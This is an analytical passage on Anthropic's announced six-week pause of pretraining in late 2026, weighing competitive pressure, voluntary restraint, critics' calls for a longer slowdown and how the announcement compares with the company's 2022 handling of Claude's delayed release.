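On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic planned to wait at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

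Anthropic's delay shows that the fear of losing does not always force labs to hurry. Anthropic was competing with a company led by a man Amodei despises, and it had been listed for only eleven days when Amodei told its new shareholders about the delay. But Anthropic was among the leaders, and a lab that is ahead or level can wait more easily than one that is behind. In 2022 OpenAI's leaders thought they were about to be overtaken, so the two cases are not directly comparable.

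The delay also did less to slow the race than it might seem, because Anthropic's competitors did not have to stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project said Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. They thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and they wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible. Amodei had written that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

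Anthropic has yielded to competition before. Earlier in 2026 it dropped a promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate protection against their risks, a change the Miami Herald linked to growing competition. A few months earlier, Amodei had complained of an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2025). The delay was also voluntary, so Amodei could shorten it if OpenAI or Google pulled ahead. In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman (2026) saw this dependence on companies' own restraint as a weakness that the feud had exposed.

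Even so, Amodei handled this delay better than Anthropic had handled Claude's in 2022, when the company held the chatbot back without announcing the delay and OpenAI wrongly thought Anthropic was about to launch. This time Amodei published the length of the delay and the reason for it. Altman can't easily check whether Anthropic is keeping to it, and he may doubt Amodei's motives, but he at least knows that Anthropic says it is waiting.
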